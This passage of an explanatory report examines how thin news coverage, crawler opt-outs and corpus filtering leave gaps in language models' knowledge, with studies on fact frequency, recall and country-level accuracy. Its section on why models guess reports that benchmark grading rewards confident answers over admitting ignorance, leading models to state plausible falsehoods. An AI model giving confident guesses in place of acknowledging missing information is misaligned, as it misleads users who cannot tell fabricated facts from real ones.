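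*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence of a cause. Li and colleagues extracted every FineWeb page that came from state media, a category that includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as government-controlled outlets. Controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. The last jump began in late 2024, when pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold while pages from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute this to independent broadcasters opting out. The figures depend on how they classify a few large organisations. Under the 2022 classification, which still counted the American agency behind Voice of America as independent, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent.

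Opting out mainly affects coverage of recent events. Common Crawl follows a site's rules on the day of the crawl and keeps the pages it collected earlier. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that over 20 percent of the text collected before 2024 in FineWeb-Edu, a smaller corpus selected from FineWeb, came from pages that their sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. Developers who use the old crawls still have years of reporting from newspapers that have since opted out, unless they remove it.

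### From crawled page to corpus

Raw web pages are full of menus, advertisements, spam and copies, so developers filter them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) lists the steps behind FineWeb. A program drops pages from unwanted addresses, extracts the main text and identifies its language. Rules then remove pages that are very short, repetitive or full of symbols, and a final step removes near-copies. Of the Common Crawl pages that passed language identification, the remaining FineWeb steps kept 33.2 percent, and the filters of C4, an older corpus, kept 46.8 percent.

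Language identification is the first filtering step that can treat regions differently. *FLUX* (2026) describes a process that estimates the probability that a page is in English, keeps it as English if the estimate is at least 0.65, and otherwise sends it to a multilingual collection. An English-language newspaper article that quotes residents at length in Yoruba could fall below that threshold. *AboutMe* (2024) inferred where website owners live from their descriptions of themselves, and found that one language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with East Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages were in several languages, so not all the removals were errors.

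The simple rules judge a page's form by counting words, symbols and common short words such as "the" and "of". The relief agency's table on Toreki has hardly any of those short words, so it would probably fail. Lists of forbidden words can reject pages because of their subject. In one test reported in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, C4's list rejected about half the pages in a collection because they discussed sexual selection, a topic in evolutionary biology. The same list could reject a news report on sexual abuse, which the press already covers thinly when the victims are disabled.

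Many developers add a quality filter that scores each page. One older kind uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a small language model. For a page of *N* words,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln P(word | the four words before it) )

To build the CCNet corpus, its developers trained a small language model on Wikipedia and discarded pages with high perplexity. Ziems and colleagues explain that this keeps neutral, semi-formal prose that resembles Wikipedia and filters out minority dialects. Names of people and villages that Wikipedia rarely mentions would also raise a page's perplexity, though probably not by much in a long article.

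FineWeb-Edu uses a newer kind of filter, a quality classifier. Its makers had a large language model rate half a million passages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They converted each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and fitted a formula that predicts the rating from those numbers:

predicted score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

The *x* values are the passage's numbers, and fitting chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the predictions match the model's ratings as closely as possible. The formula can then score hundreds of millions of passages with little compute, and the filter keeps those that score at least 3. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 9.7 percent of FineWeb's text since 2022 passes. If the process keeps similar shares of pages and text, about 3 percent of the English pages that enter it reach FineWeb-Edu.

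A score of this kind partly measures style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reformatted pages to look like Wikipedia articles and found that this reversed the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision on about 7 percent of them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that the classifier for another corpus, DCLM, passed 89.7 percent of the output of Iocaine, a program that feeds nonsense to unwanted crawlers. In practice, earlier filters removed all of this output before it reached the classifier.

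There is less evidence that quality scores are biased by region. *QuRating* (2024) found only a mild preference for European websites when selecting pages by writing style, and weaker geographic effects than social ones. But these comparisons cover pages about many subjects, and no one seems to have run local news reports through the filters and counted how many pass.

Removing duplicates does much less harm to thinly covered events, since in principle one copy always remains. But a program that looks for near-copies might treat several documents as one if they follow a template, such as weekly situation reports in which only the place names and numbers change. FineWeb's makers remove duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that stays online can enter the corpus repeatedly. Li and colleagues extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual companion, or 58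 million when each is counted once.

### How much of a corpus is news

For years the standard reference was a 2021 audit of C4 by Dodge and colleagues. According to a summary by Ziems and colleagues, C4 leaned heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news sites such as the *New York Times*, and most of its documents dated from after 2011. The audited corpus predates the wave of opt-outs.

Newer audits suggest that news makes up a single-digit percentage of training data. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, removed 1,158 news sites from a version of FineWeb-Edu that already excluded sites with opt-outs, and the corpus shrank by about 4 percent. State media made up 0.36 percent of the English pages in FineWeb in 2013 and 0.19 percent in 2025. These figures use different lists of outlets and different corpora, so they can't be added up.

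A small share of a corpus is still a lot of text. One percent of FineWeb, which has more than 15 trillion tokens of English, would be 150 billion tokens, or over 170 million articles of the average length in Infini-News. That is plenty for events like the Halvern flood, but we can't tell from that whether a particular report on Toreki is included.

### What models lose without the opted-out pages

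Fan and colleagues tested how opt-outs affect a model. They took FineWeb-Edu and removed every page from sites that barred AI crawlers as of January 2025. This cut the text by 8 percent, with news, science and health sites among the largest losses. They then trained three models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. One used the full corpus, one used the version without opted-out pages, and one used a version that also lacked the 1,158 news sites.

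Training on the full corpus gave an average score of 42.5 percent on ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 42.8 percent without the opted-out pages and 42.6 percent when the news sites were also removed. Scores did not drop on questions about political claims or facts that change over time, but fell on facts from tables and lists and on deliberately misleading claims. When the researchers added the opted-out medical pages back late in a much longer training run, the score on one medical test rose from 61.4 to 63.0 percent.

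Republication probably explains much of this. Even after the removal, 0.267 percent of documents contained a 50-word passage that also appeared on the *New York Times* site, down from 0.354 percent, and many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had reprinted. Reprints give a *Times* story many ways into a corpus, whereas the only report on a local event can enter only from the site that published it.

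The result therefore offers little reassurance about omissions. The standard tests cover school science, common sense and subjects with Wikipedia articles, all facts that many pages repeat. Fan and colleagues also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about specific details in *Times* articles. The model trained on everything answered 28.9 percent correctly, and the one trained without opted-out pages answered 27.5 percent. The researchers read this as a loss of specific knowledge, but with 1,000 questions, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 1.4 points, and models this small retain few such details. Whether larger models would lose more remains untested.

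### Private corpora and licensing deals

Researchers can audit FineWeb because its makers published it, but the outlines commercial developers release don't show how many articles came from which outlets. Common Crawl supplied 82 percent of the raw tokens behind GPT-3, but that model dates from 2020, so the figure is a weak guide to current models. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues say they cannot connect a site's rules to its presence in any commercial training set.

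Licensing makes it even harder to guess what the private corpora contain, because a developer that pays can use articles that others cannot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, *The Times*, *Bild*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* all admitted OpenAI's crawlers while barring others, and they attributed such exceptions to licensing agreements. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reports that the magazine publisher is the latest large company to sign a multi-year agreement with Meta. Other publishers have gone to court. Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of both groups in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, and recently added a suit by Canadian publishers against Anthropic.

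The publishers in these examples are large and well known, and other sites reprint their kind of reporting anyway. Apple's deals may be an exception. It has offered agreements to more than 20 news organisations, some local, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*. The stated purpose is to bring their journalism to Siri users, which doesn't require training a model on it. For most deals, outsiders don't know whether a developer may train on the articles, how far back the archive goes, or how many articles have entered a training corpus.

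### Do other sources fill the gap?

Wikipedia is an obvious source to check, because developers value it and its volunteers can write about events without an editor assigning the story. *Poor attention* (Ruprechter, Burghardt and Helic, 2023) examines 17,490 articles about events between 2016 and 2020 from the English, German, Spanish and Italian editions. In the English edition, 67.9 percent of the event articles were about high-income countries, with the United States and the United Kingdom alone accounting for 30.3 percent. Only 2.1 percent, or 167 articles, were about low-income countries, which have nearly a tenth of the world's people.

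Part of this imbalance comes from sport, which made up more than half of the English event articles. Disasters made up only 12.4 percent, and poorer countries were better represented among them. Even so, when Kabul University and Vienna were attacked within twelve hours of each other in November 2020, the Kabul attack killed more people but received less coverage. By 2022 it had articles in 26 language editions, compared with 35 for the Vienna attack, and its English article had far fewer edits and readers.

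When an event in a poor country had a Wikipedia article that people read, the article tended to attract more readers than the country's income would suggest. On English Wikipedia, articles about events in Sudan had the highest median number of views. Ruprechter and colleagues think this is because only the most serious events in such countries get an article at all. They can't confirm this with their data, which began with events listed in Wikidata and so left out any event that no volunteer had entered there. Wikipedia's rules also ask editors to cite published sources, often news reports, so it is hard to write an article about an event that the press missed.

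The corpora contain a lot of government text. Patents were prominent in C4, and europa.eu, the European Union's website, is among the most common domains in Common Crawl. Both come from wealthy administrations with large websites. In some smaller languages, state media supply a substantial share of the text. They account for 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual companion corpus, 7.8 percent of the Belarusian pages and 6.8 percent of the Khmer pages, and in all three languages most of those pages come from outlets under government control. Such outlets may report a flood that foreign papers ignore, but are unlikely to do so if it embarrasses the government.

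Aid agencies are the most promising source for places like Toreki, but none of these audits counts their pages separately, so their share of any corpus is unknown.

Residents often post about disasters themselves, and for many small events their posts are the only account. Most of those posts are on platforms that require a login, which keeps them out of Common Crawl. CC-News did collect some pages from the discussion site Reddit, nearly 20,000 of its 104 million in the first half of 2023.

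## How does scarce or missing text become a gap in the model's knowledge?

Even when a page gets past the paywalls, crawlers and filters, the model may not learn the facts in it. How well it learns a fact depends largely on how many other pages state the same thing. Models usually learn a fact that appears in thousands of documents, often miss one that appears in a handful, and can rarely supply one that appears in none. A model that lacks a fact may still give a plausible answer, which makes the gap hard to notice.

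### How repetition builds a memory

During pretraining, the model's error on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose the corpus includes the relief agency's table, and the model gives the correct death toll of 40 a probability of 5 percent, based on what it has learned about floods in general. The error is about 3.0. Learning the toll perfectly would reduce that error to zero, but only for one token among trillions. Halvern's toll appears in 500 documents, so learning it reduces the error in each of them.

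The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains these gaps in terms of the weight updates that each fact causes. A fact's expected contribution to the updates is proportional to its frequency in the corpus. Updates from a rare fact are few and erratic, and later updates from common material often overwrite them. Training also rewards a good generic guess. A model that has learned what floods in poor rural districts usually look like will have a low average error on such pages without storing the details of any particular flood.

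Repetition also keeps a fact from fading. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into pretraining and tracked the probabilities that the model gave them. Knowledge built up through many tiny updates and gradually decayed unless the fact appeared again. In related work with synthetic data, models could answer questions about a fact only if their training data phrased it in several different ways, and more variety helped markedly. Halvern has an advantage here too, because its 500 documents by different writers phrase the same facts in many ways, while Toreki has one table row.

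Whether a model knows a fact seems to depend on when the fact appears in training as well as how often. *LMEnt* (2025), which follows facts through pretraining, shows models both learning and forgetting facts throughout. But rarity can also make later learning harder. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers trained existing models further on updated information about entities such as places. The models briefly learned new facts about entities that had been common in their original training data. They learned little or nothing new about rare entities, and never acquired several at all. If this holds generally, a district that the press has always ignored will be harder for a model to learn about even when someone does report on it.

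### Counting the documents behind an answer

The best-known measurement of this effect is by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They ran a program over 2.1 terabytes of training text to record which people, places and things each document mentions. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they then counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is rough, because when they checked 300 documents counted this way by hand, 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something relevant.

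Even so, accuracy closely tracked the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000. Questions about rare facts might be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues checked how well people answered them when they could read the background text. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

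They also tested for cause and effect. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4 and picked 100 trivia questions at each level of relevant-document count. They then deleted every relevant document for those questions, about 30 percent of the corpus, and retrained the model. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions with few, because the first model couldn't answer them either. This is close to a direct test of omission, and for a model of that size, it would have made little difference whether Toreki's one row got through the filters.

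Collecting more web text may not help much, because different corpora have little text on the same topics. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, including C4 and Wikipedia. The rank correlations between corpora ran from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order.

Their other forecast has held up less well. They extended the trend in BLOOM's accuracy on rare facts and estimated that a model would need about 10¹⁸ parameters to match people. Today's models are much smaller than that but recall far more than BLOOM did, as later results in this section show.

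Size and frequency can partly stand in for each other. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. An automated system checked each reference's title, authors, year and other details against bibliographic databases and gave it a score from 0 to 1. For 16 models whose size is public, they fitted this formula:

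quality = σ(*α* log₁₀ *P* + *β* log₁₀ *S* + *γ*)

*P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Together, *P* and *S* explained 60 percent of the variation in quality. The proposed explanation is that a model stores more facts than it has room to keep separate, so the facts interfere with one another. Frequent repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger model has less interference.

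In a simpler linear version of the fit, ten times as many parameters added about 0.22 to the score within the Llama family of models, and ten times as many publications added about 0.08 across all the families. By that arithmetic, a model would need a little over twice as many parameters to score as well on a topic with a tenth of the publications. This estimate is rough because *S* counts publications, not training documents, and a topic with more publications also has more facts to learn. It also doesn't apply to a topic with no publications, since the logarithm of zero is undefined.

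### When the answer isn't in the corpus

Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no relevant documents, because a count of zero usually meant that their program had misidentified a name. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied questions with no relevant documents. They used nanochat, a family of small models pretrained on a public corpus, a version of FineWeb-Edu with 97 million documents.

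The researchers took 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, which are drawn from Google searches, and 10,570 from SQuAD, which are about Wikipedia passages. For each question, a keyword search fetched the 100 most promising documents in the corpus, and a program searched them for the text of the correct answer. A language model then read the 256 words on either side of each match to decide whether the passage answered the question. This last step matters because an answer often appears by coincidence. One document mentioned South Carolina, the correct answer to a question about a basketball championship, but only as the winner of a different game.

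Gu and colleagues call a question supported if at least one document passed all the checks. These results are for a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters. A response counted as correct if it contained the correct answer word for word.

| | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a supporting document | 66.2% | 70.9% |
| Closed-book accuracy, answer in the corpus | 19.6% | 11.4% |
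| Closed-book accuracy, answer not found in the corpus | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy with a supporting passage supplied, answer in the corpus | 46.8% | 46.5% |

Without a supporting document, the model almost never answered correctly. Ambiguous questions probably explain some of the failures, since a question about "last year's" championship has no fixed answer. The search could also have missed supporting documents outside the top 100, but if it had missed many, the model should have answered more of these questions correctly.

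Gu and colleagues sorted the supported questions into four groups by number of verified documents: 1 to 5, 6 to 20, 21 to 50, and 51 or more. Most questions fell into the two lowest groups. Closed-book accuracy in the top group was more than double that in the bottom group. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, showed no such pattern. Their closed-book accuracy was below 1 percent, too low for the number of documents to make a difference.

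Supplying a 200-word passage containing the answer more than doubled the accuracy of the 1.9-billion-parameter model and made frequency matter less. Prior exposure was still associated with better answers. When Gu and colleagues gave the same model the original Wikipedia passage for each SQuAD question, it answered 67.2 percent of the supported questions and 55.4 percent of the unsupported ones. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 5 when another language model grades the answers for meaning, so some of the advantage comes from wording the answer as expected. Receiving only an irrelevant passage lowered another model of the same size from 19.8 to 15.2 percent on Natural Questions. Something similar could happen when a user asks about Toreki and the model is given a passage about Halvern.

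Nanochat's largest versions have 2.2 billion parameters, far fewer than any leading model. The ordering of the results probably carries over to large models, but the percentages won't. A larger model can store facts from fewer documents, and may infer some facts that appear in no document.

### Stored but out of reach

The frontier models that Calderon and colleagues tested had encoded nearly all of the Wikipedia facts in the test, and their errors usually came from failing to recall them. Much of the progress in encoding came from making models larger. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion. Recall did not improve as much, so a larger share of the bigger models' errors were failures to recall a fact they had encoded.

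Rarity now harms models mainly when they try to recall a fact. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least and most visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. These are the figures for Gemini 3 Pro.

| | Least visited pages | Most visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Encoded facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

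Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all facts that the model can state straight away, about 60 percent for the least visited pages and 84 percent for the most visited. Reasoning helps most where recall is weakest, but even with reasoning the frontier models failed to produce 11 to 12 percent of the facts.

Whether a model recalls a fact can depend on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of encoded facts when the question ran in the same direction as the source text, and 74 percent when it was reversed. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice tests, so the models could recognise the right answer when they saw it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) adds that recognition and recall emerge at different points in training, in the same order across model families and sizes. For local news, this could mean that a model recognises a village's flood when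 a user describes it but omits it from a list of the year's floods.

Reasoning recovered only 5 to 20 percent of the facts that the encoding test classed as not stored, a far lower share than for encoded facts, so longer reasoning is a poor substitute for a missing document. Some of the recovered facts may have been in the weights after all, since the test can miss a stored fact, and models may have worked out others from related knowledge.

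Even the rarest facts in the test had a Wikipedia page, usually with sources and copies on other sites. The 94.5 percent figure therefore applies only to obscure facts that somebody considered worth an entry. Nobody has a matching figure for facts recorded only as a row in an agency's table.

### When documents disagree

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) present *ElephantBench*, a test that gets closer to the neglected part of the web. They started from pages that a quality classifier had rejected and looked for pairs of pages that gave different answers to the same question. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. Language models and human reviewers checked each disagreement, leaving 1,094 questions, each with at least two documented answers.

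Pan and colleagues asked 32 models these questions without giving them any documents. They counted an answer as complete if it contained every documented account and no errors, and as partial if it contained only some of the accounts.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
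| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The strongest models knew at least one answer to nearly every question, and when their answers were incomplete, they had usually missed the second account. Reasoning helped some models considerably, adding 14 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's complete answers, but it slightly lowered the scores of the two smallest Qwen models tested. For 206 questions, no model gave every account.

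To see whether the amount of text explained this, Pan and colleagues counted the documents that supported each side of a disagreement. More documents for the better-supported account went with fewer outright failures. An increase of one standard deviation in support for the less common account went with a rise of 15 points in complete answers and a matching fall in partial ones. So even when a fact has plenty of documents in total, one version of it can be thinly covered and drop out of the model's answers.

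These models' developers don't disclose their training data, so Pan and colleagues took their counts from a public corpus instead. The link is only a correlation. A partial answer also doesn't always show a gap in knowledge, because later training may have taught a model to leave out a date that most sources contradict, which is often the right choice for a birthday.

The scores also differed by subject. Averaged over the models, 38.7 percent of answers about people, organisations and events were complete, compared with 22.7 percent for news events and public information and 12.0 percent for government and civic affairs. Pan and colleagues suggest that developers' heavy use of Wikipedia favours prominent people and events over details such as vote counts, which local reporters typically record.

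The test's makers started with rejected pages and kept a question only if they could confirm each answer from authoritative sources elsewhere on the web. This makes the answers reliable but excludes any fact that appears only on rejected pages. Toreki's flood, for example, could not have become a question because only one document records it.

### What people don't bother to write

So far the number of documents about something has served as a measure of how well a model can know it, but it is a poor measure of how often things happen. Gordon and Van Durme named this mismatch reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). They searched about a trillion words of web text from around 2006 and found "murdered" 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. In that text, people "were late" fifteen times as often as they "were on time", and mentions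 of someone's eyes outnumbered mentions of someone's spleen by almost 400 to one.

Their crash figures, which compare the number of mentions with the number of crashes in the United States in 2006, are the closest to news.

| | Crashes | Mentions in text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

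The last column is only illustrative, because the text covers more than one year and more than one country. Still, no plausible correction would close a gap of that size. A system that treated text as a fair sample of the world would estimate that planes crash more than twice as often as motorcycles.

Gordon and Van Durme give several reasons why people leave facts out of what they write. People omit what their readers already expect, so nobody writes "I paid for the book and then I owned it". They mention what they value, so a reporter covering a forest fire will count the homes lost but probably not the deer. Even unusual facts go unmentioned if they are trivial, and each kind of writing has its own preferences. The news values that Galtung and Ruge listed are the preferences of journalism.

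Missing text affects a model's generalizations as well as its knowledge of individual facts. Cyc, an early project to give computers common sense, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from that time in its database were. A language model could similarly treat floods as rare in a region where nobody reports them. It could also treat a country that appears in the news only during wars as permanently at war, and its conflict forecasts may then rely on the country's name instead of evidence.

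Gordon and Van Durme measured word counts and the output of older programs that extract facts from text, and did not test a language model. A large model's training data includes medical textbooks, so it surely gives the right answer about spleens. Text also implies some things that nobody set out to report. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "the third flood in Toreki since spring" would imply two earlier ones. Such hints help a model learn general patterns, but they rarely include a date or a death toll.

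### Why a model guesses

Models with no information about an event such as Toreki's flood often produce a plausible date and death toll instead of a statement that the information is missing. Researchers call such confident falsehoods hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, traces them to both stages of training.

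In pretraining, the model learns to produce text like that in its corpus. People who write about a birthday nearly always state the date, so the model learns to state one too, even for a person whose birthday it never saw. It could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know", but pretraining rewards predicting text, which it would then do very badly.

Some facts are arbitrary, meaning that they cannot be inferred from patterns in the data. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model's error rate on such facts after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. An earlier version of the result appeared in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

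Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 80 million concern 40,000 famous people, each mentioned 2,000 times. The other 20 million come from obituaries and local notices, and each concerns a different person who appears nowhere else. (A real corpus would also have people mentioned two or three times.) In this example, 20 percent of the statements appear only once.

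A statement drawn at random from the corpus has a 20 percent chance of concerning someone whom no other statement mentions. If the next statement from the same sources is like the ones already collected, it has about a 20 percent chance of concerning someone new. That person's birthday is not in the training data, so a guess will be right about once in 365 tries. If questions about birthdays arrive in the same proportions as the statements did, the model should get about 20 percent of them wrong.

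The theorem includes some corrections. For a corpus with *N* examples, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of examples seen once and *E* is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, *δ*, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies in the text, and is usually small after pretraining. With *s* at 0.20 and *N* at 100 million examples, the second term is 0.005 and the third is 0.015, so the error rate is at least 18 percent, less *δ*. With only 1,000 examples, the third term alone would be 2.4, making the bound negative and therefore useless. The theorem is thus informative about large classes of facts, but cannot give an error rate for one district's floods.

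The 20 percent also depends on who is asking. In this example, 80 percent of the questions are about famous people. Small-town residents asking about their neighbours would see a far higher error rate from the same model.

Experimental results agree with the theory, though they come from very simple settings. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) trained small models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 made-up records at a time. False statements became more common as the share of facts seen only once rose. The bound applies only loosely to real events because they are less arbitrary than birthdays. For example, a model may know the rainy season in Toreki's region and guess the right month.

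Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the tests that developers use to compare models often discourage it. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". When a model is 10 percent sure of an answer, guessing therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded this way. They suggest stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 percent sure.

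Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested abstention on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in a follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained when its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered the number of correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. Once the questions stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

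Training can therefore change a model's tendency to guess, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. A model that abstained reliably would still lack information about Toreki's flood, but users could see from its refusal that something is missing.

### Facts that never entered the sample

Turing's method uses the seen-once share to estimate the chance that the next example from the same source will be new. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* defines this "missing mass" only for new draws from the distribution that produced the training sample. The estimate therefore doesn't cover everything a model has missed, because an event that nobody writes about has no chance of being drawn.

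Suppose two regions each had 100 floods, and a corpus has 200 documents about each region's floods. In the first region, every flood has at least one document. In the second, reporters covered ten floods, with 20 documents each, and did not cover the other 90.

| | First region | Second region |
|---|---|---|
| Floods that happened | 100 | 100 |
| Floods with at least one document | 100 | 10 |
| Floods with exactly one document | 40 | 0 |
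| Seen-once share of the 200 documents | 20% | 0% |
| Floods missing from the corpus | 0 | 90 |

The seen-once share makes the second region look complete and the first look patchy, when the reverse is true. The estimate is still accurate about the next document, which for the second region will probably concern one of the same ten floods.

Filtering can mislead in the same way. If a quality filter removed 40 documents, each the only record of a flood in the first region, the seen-once share would fall from 20 percent to zero, while the number of missing floods would rise from zero to 40. Reprints cause a smaller distortion. A report that three websites copy no longer counts as seen once, even though only one reporter investigated.

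Finding the 90 missing floods would require a count that doesn't depend on the press, perhaps from river gauges, because no calculation on the documents alone can recover them.

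## Which places and groups do models know less about?

Language models are less accurate about poor countries than about rich ones. The gap is wide for official statistics, but in newer models it has nearly closed for simple facts, such as which country a large city is in. The evidence about groups of people is more indirect. None of the country audits can show that thin press coverage causes the gap between countries.

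### National statistics

To compare countries fairly, an audit needs facts that somebody has recorded for all of them, whether or not the press took an interest. The World Bank publishes such figures for about 200 countries. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models released in 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, for 11 of these figures, among them population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions per person. Each model received 2,225 questions. For a model's answer *a* and the World Bank's figure *b*,

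error = |*a* − *b*| / max(*a*, *b*)

so answering 10 percent when the true unemployment rate is 5 percent gives an error of 0.5.

The average error was 0.32 for North America and 0.46 for sub-Saharan Africa. It rose steadily as income fell, from 0.35 in the richest group of countries to 0.48 in the poorest. Figures for rich countries are easier to guess partly because nearly all of these countries supply electricity to everyone, so "100 percent" is usually right. But emissions, renewable energy and unemployment contributed most to the gaps, and no single guess is usually right for those. The World Bank's tables cover Chad as well as France, so the difference probably comes from how often other documents repeat the figures.

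Newer models show the same pattern. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about population and health, each asked about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Native speakers of Nigerian languages wrote the questions, and the correct answers came from official statistics. In English, the models correctly answered 20.1 percent of the questions about Nigeria, 49.2 percent about the UK and 50.2 percent about the US. The three strongest, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored 28 or 29 percent on Nigeria and between 66 and 79 percent on the other two countries.

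Some of this gap may come from the choice of questions. One 2025 report on a 2024 survey supplied 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers and may be too recent for some of the models. Afolabi and colleagues reject that explanation because the models did no better on questions about Nigeria's 2006 census, scoring 9.2 percent. But only three questions draw on that census.

The researchers asked Claude Opus 5 another 6,689 questions, in English, about all 54 African countries. It answered 97.7 percent of the politics questions and 95.8 percent of the culture questions correctly, but only 26.0 percent of the statistics questions. Overall scores ranged from 28.8 percent for Chad to 58.4 percent for Morocco. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that the model did poorly on statistics because they are mostly in tables inside PDF reports, while training corpora consist mostly of prose.

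British and American agencies publish tables too, so the format alone can't explain why models do better on their figures. Journalists in those countries often report a new birth rate in many articles, and the Nigerian figures may lack that repetition, though the study did not test this. The wrong answers also don't prove Afolabi and colleagues' conclusion that the facts are missing from the weights. Calderon and colleagues distinguish encoding from recall, and the models may have encoded the facts but failed to recall them.

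### Do the gaps shrink as models grow?

Models know fewer simple facts about some places than about others. *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models* (Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models on four indicators, one of which tests whether a model can name the country that a city belongs to. These are the percentages of correct answers on this test for some of the models.

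| Model | Capitals, Europe | Capitals, Africa | Cities over 100,000 people, Europe | Cities over 100,000 people, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (110 million parameters) | 74.0 | 55.6 | 37.2 | 19.2 |
| RoBERTa (125 million) | 60.0 | 18.5 | 32.5 | 12.4 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 94.0 | 83.3 | 71.0 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 90.0 | 88.9 | 70.5 | 70.6 |
| GPT-3.5 (undisclosed) | 82.0 | 90.7 | 70.9 | 80.6 |

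The gap between Africa and Europe is large in BERT and RoBERTa but gone in Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Decoupes and colleagues still describe Africa as the continent that models understand least, but their figures for Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 don't support that claim.

The other indicators measure how models represent places. One is the share of large cities whose names appear whole in a model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it works with. BERT's vocabulary contains the names of 23 percent of Europe's large cities and 5 percent of Africa's. This indicator is of little use for newer models, which break most names into fragments.

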